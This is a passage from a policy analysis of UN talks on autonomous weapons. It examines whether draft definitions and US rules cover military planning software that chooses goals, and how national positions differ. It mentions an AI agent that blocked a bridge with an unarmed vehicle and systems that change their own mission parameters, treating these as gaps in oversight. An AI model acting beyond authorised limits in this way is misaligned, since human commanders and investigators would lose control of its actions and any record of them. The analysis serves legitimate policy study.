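The table does not show how lopsided the numbers are. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* also counts states that were merely open to negotiating one, but its total is still about three-quarters of the number of parties to the convention. Under a consensus rule, that majority could not outvote Russia or the United States.

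Supporters of a treaty disagree about where to negotiate it. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules must now pursue them in another forum, as states did with landmines. South Africa, which also wanted negotiations, warned in September that separate forums could deepen divisions. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stricter and completed sooner, but the states most likely to build planning weapons could decline to join.

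### Whether the rules reach planning

These rules mostly apply to a weapon that selects and attacks targets. A planner may have its greatest effect earlier, when it selects which goal to pursue, which routes to close and which options to show an officer.

The UN texts define autonomous weapons broadly. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's draft of 18 December, describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A simple drone and the planning software at headquarters that directs it could together form such a combination, unless an officer's click to confirm counts as an intervention.

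Adding "identify" to "select and engage" could narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon. Participants in consultations in January disagreed over the addition, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. If a weapon must do all three to meet the definition, a government could argue that its drone falls outside it because software at headquarters has already identified the target and the drone only selects and engages.

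On the last day of the September session, the chair recorded two understandings that work against such narrow readings, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first is that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what engineers designed it to do. The second is that a weapon can still meet the definition when people have chosen a class of targets, if the system selects which objects in that class to attack. The Russian drone that looked for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would probably count, but not if its operators had picked out those particular tanks as a group, because a "specific group of targets" that the attackers themselves have determined is treated differently.

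The term "capability" still refers to identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and the agent did none of these when it blocked the bridge with an unarmed vehicle. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so the vehicle on its own also falls outside the American rule. The Senate draft covers military AI as well as weapons and might apply to the agent, but the records it requires concern the choice of targets. Investigators might therefore find no record of why the vehicle blocked the bridge, even if they had a complete log of why the drone never fired.

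The older law covers more, because the duty of constant care also applies to moving a vehicle. However, that duty binds the people who run the operation and does not specify how they should supervise a machine that makes its own plans.

The September report doesn't limit how far a system may change its own mission parameters, which is the rule that would matter most to a planner because it decides how much goal reasoning is lawful. France told the preparatory meeting that experts still had to work on such limits, and on legal reviews of modified systems, testing and putting accountability into practice. Before the group settled the final text, Turkey put on record that it understood one paragraph as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. An order to "end missile fire from this province" is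 also such a parameter, and on a generous reading almost any plan would fit within it.

The expert group could close this gap in 2027 and 2028 by applying its rules to any software that sets or changes the goal, order or combination of attacks, wherever it runs. A definition that broad would need careful wording because it could also cover programs that schedule fuel deliveries. It would also face opposition from those who had the sentence on human review of AI-identified targets deleted in September, because that sentence came closest to covering planning software at headquarters.
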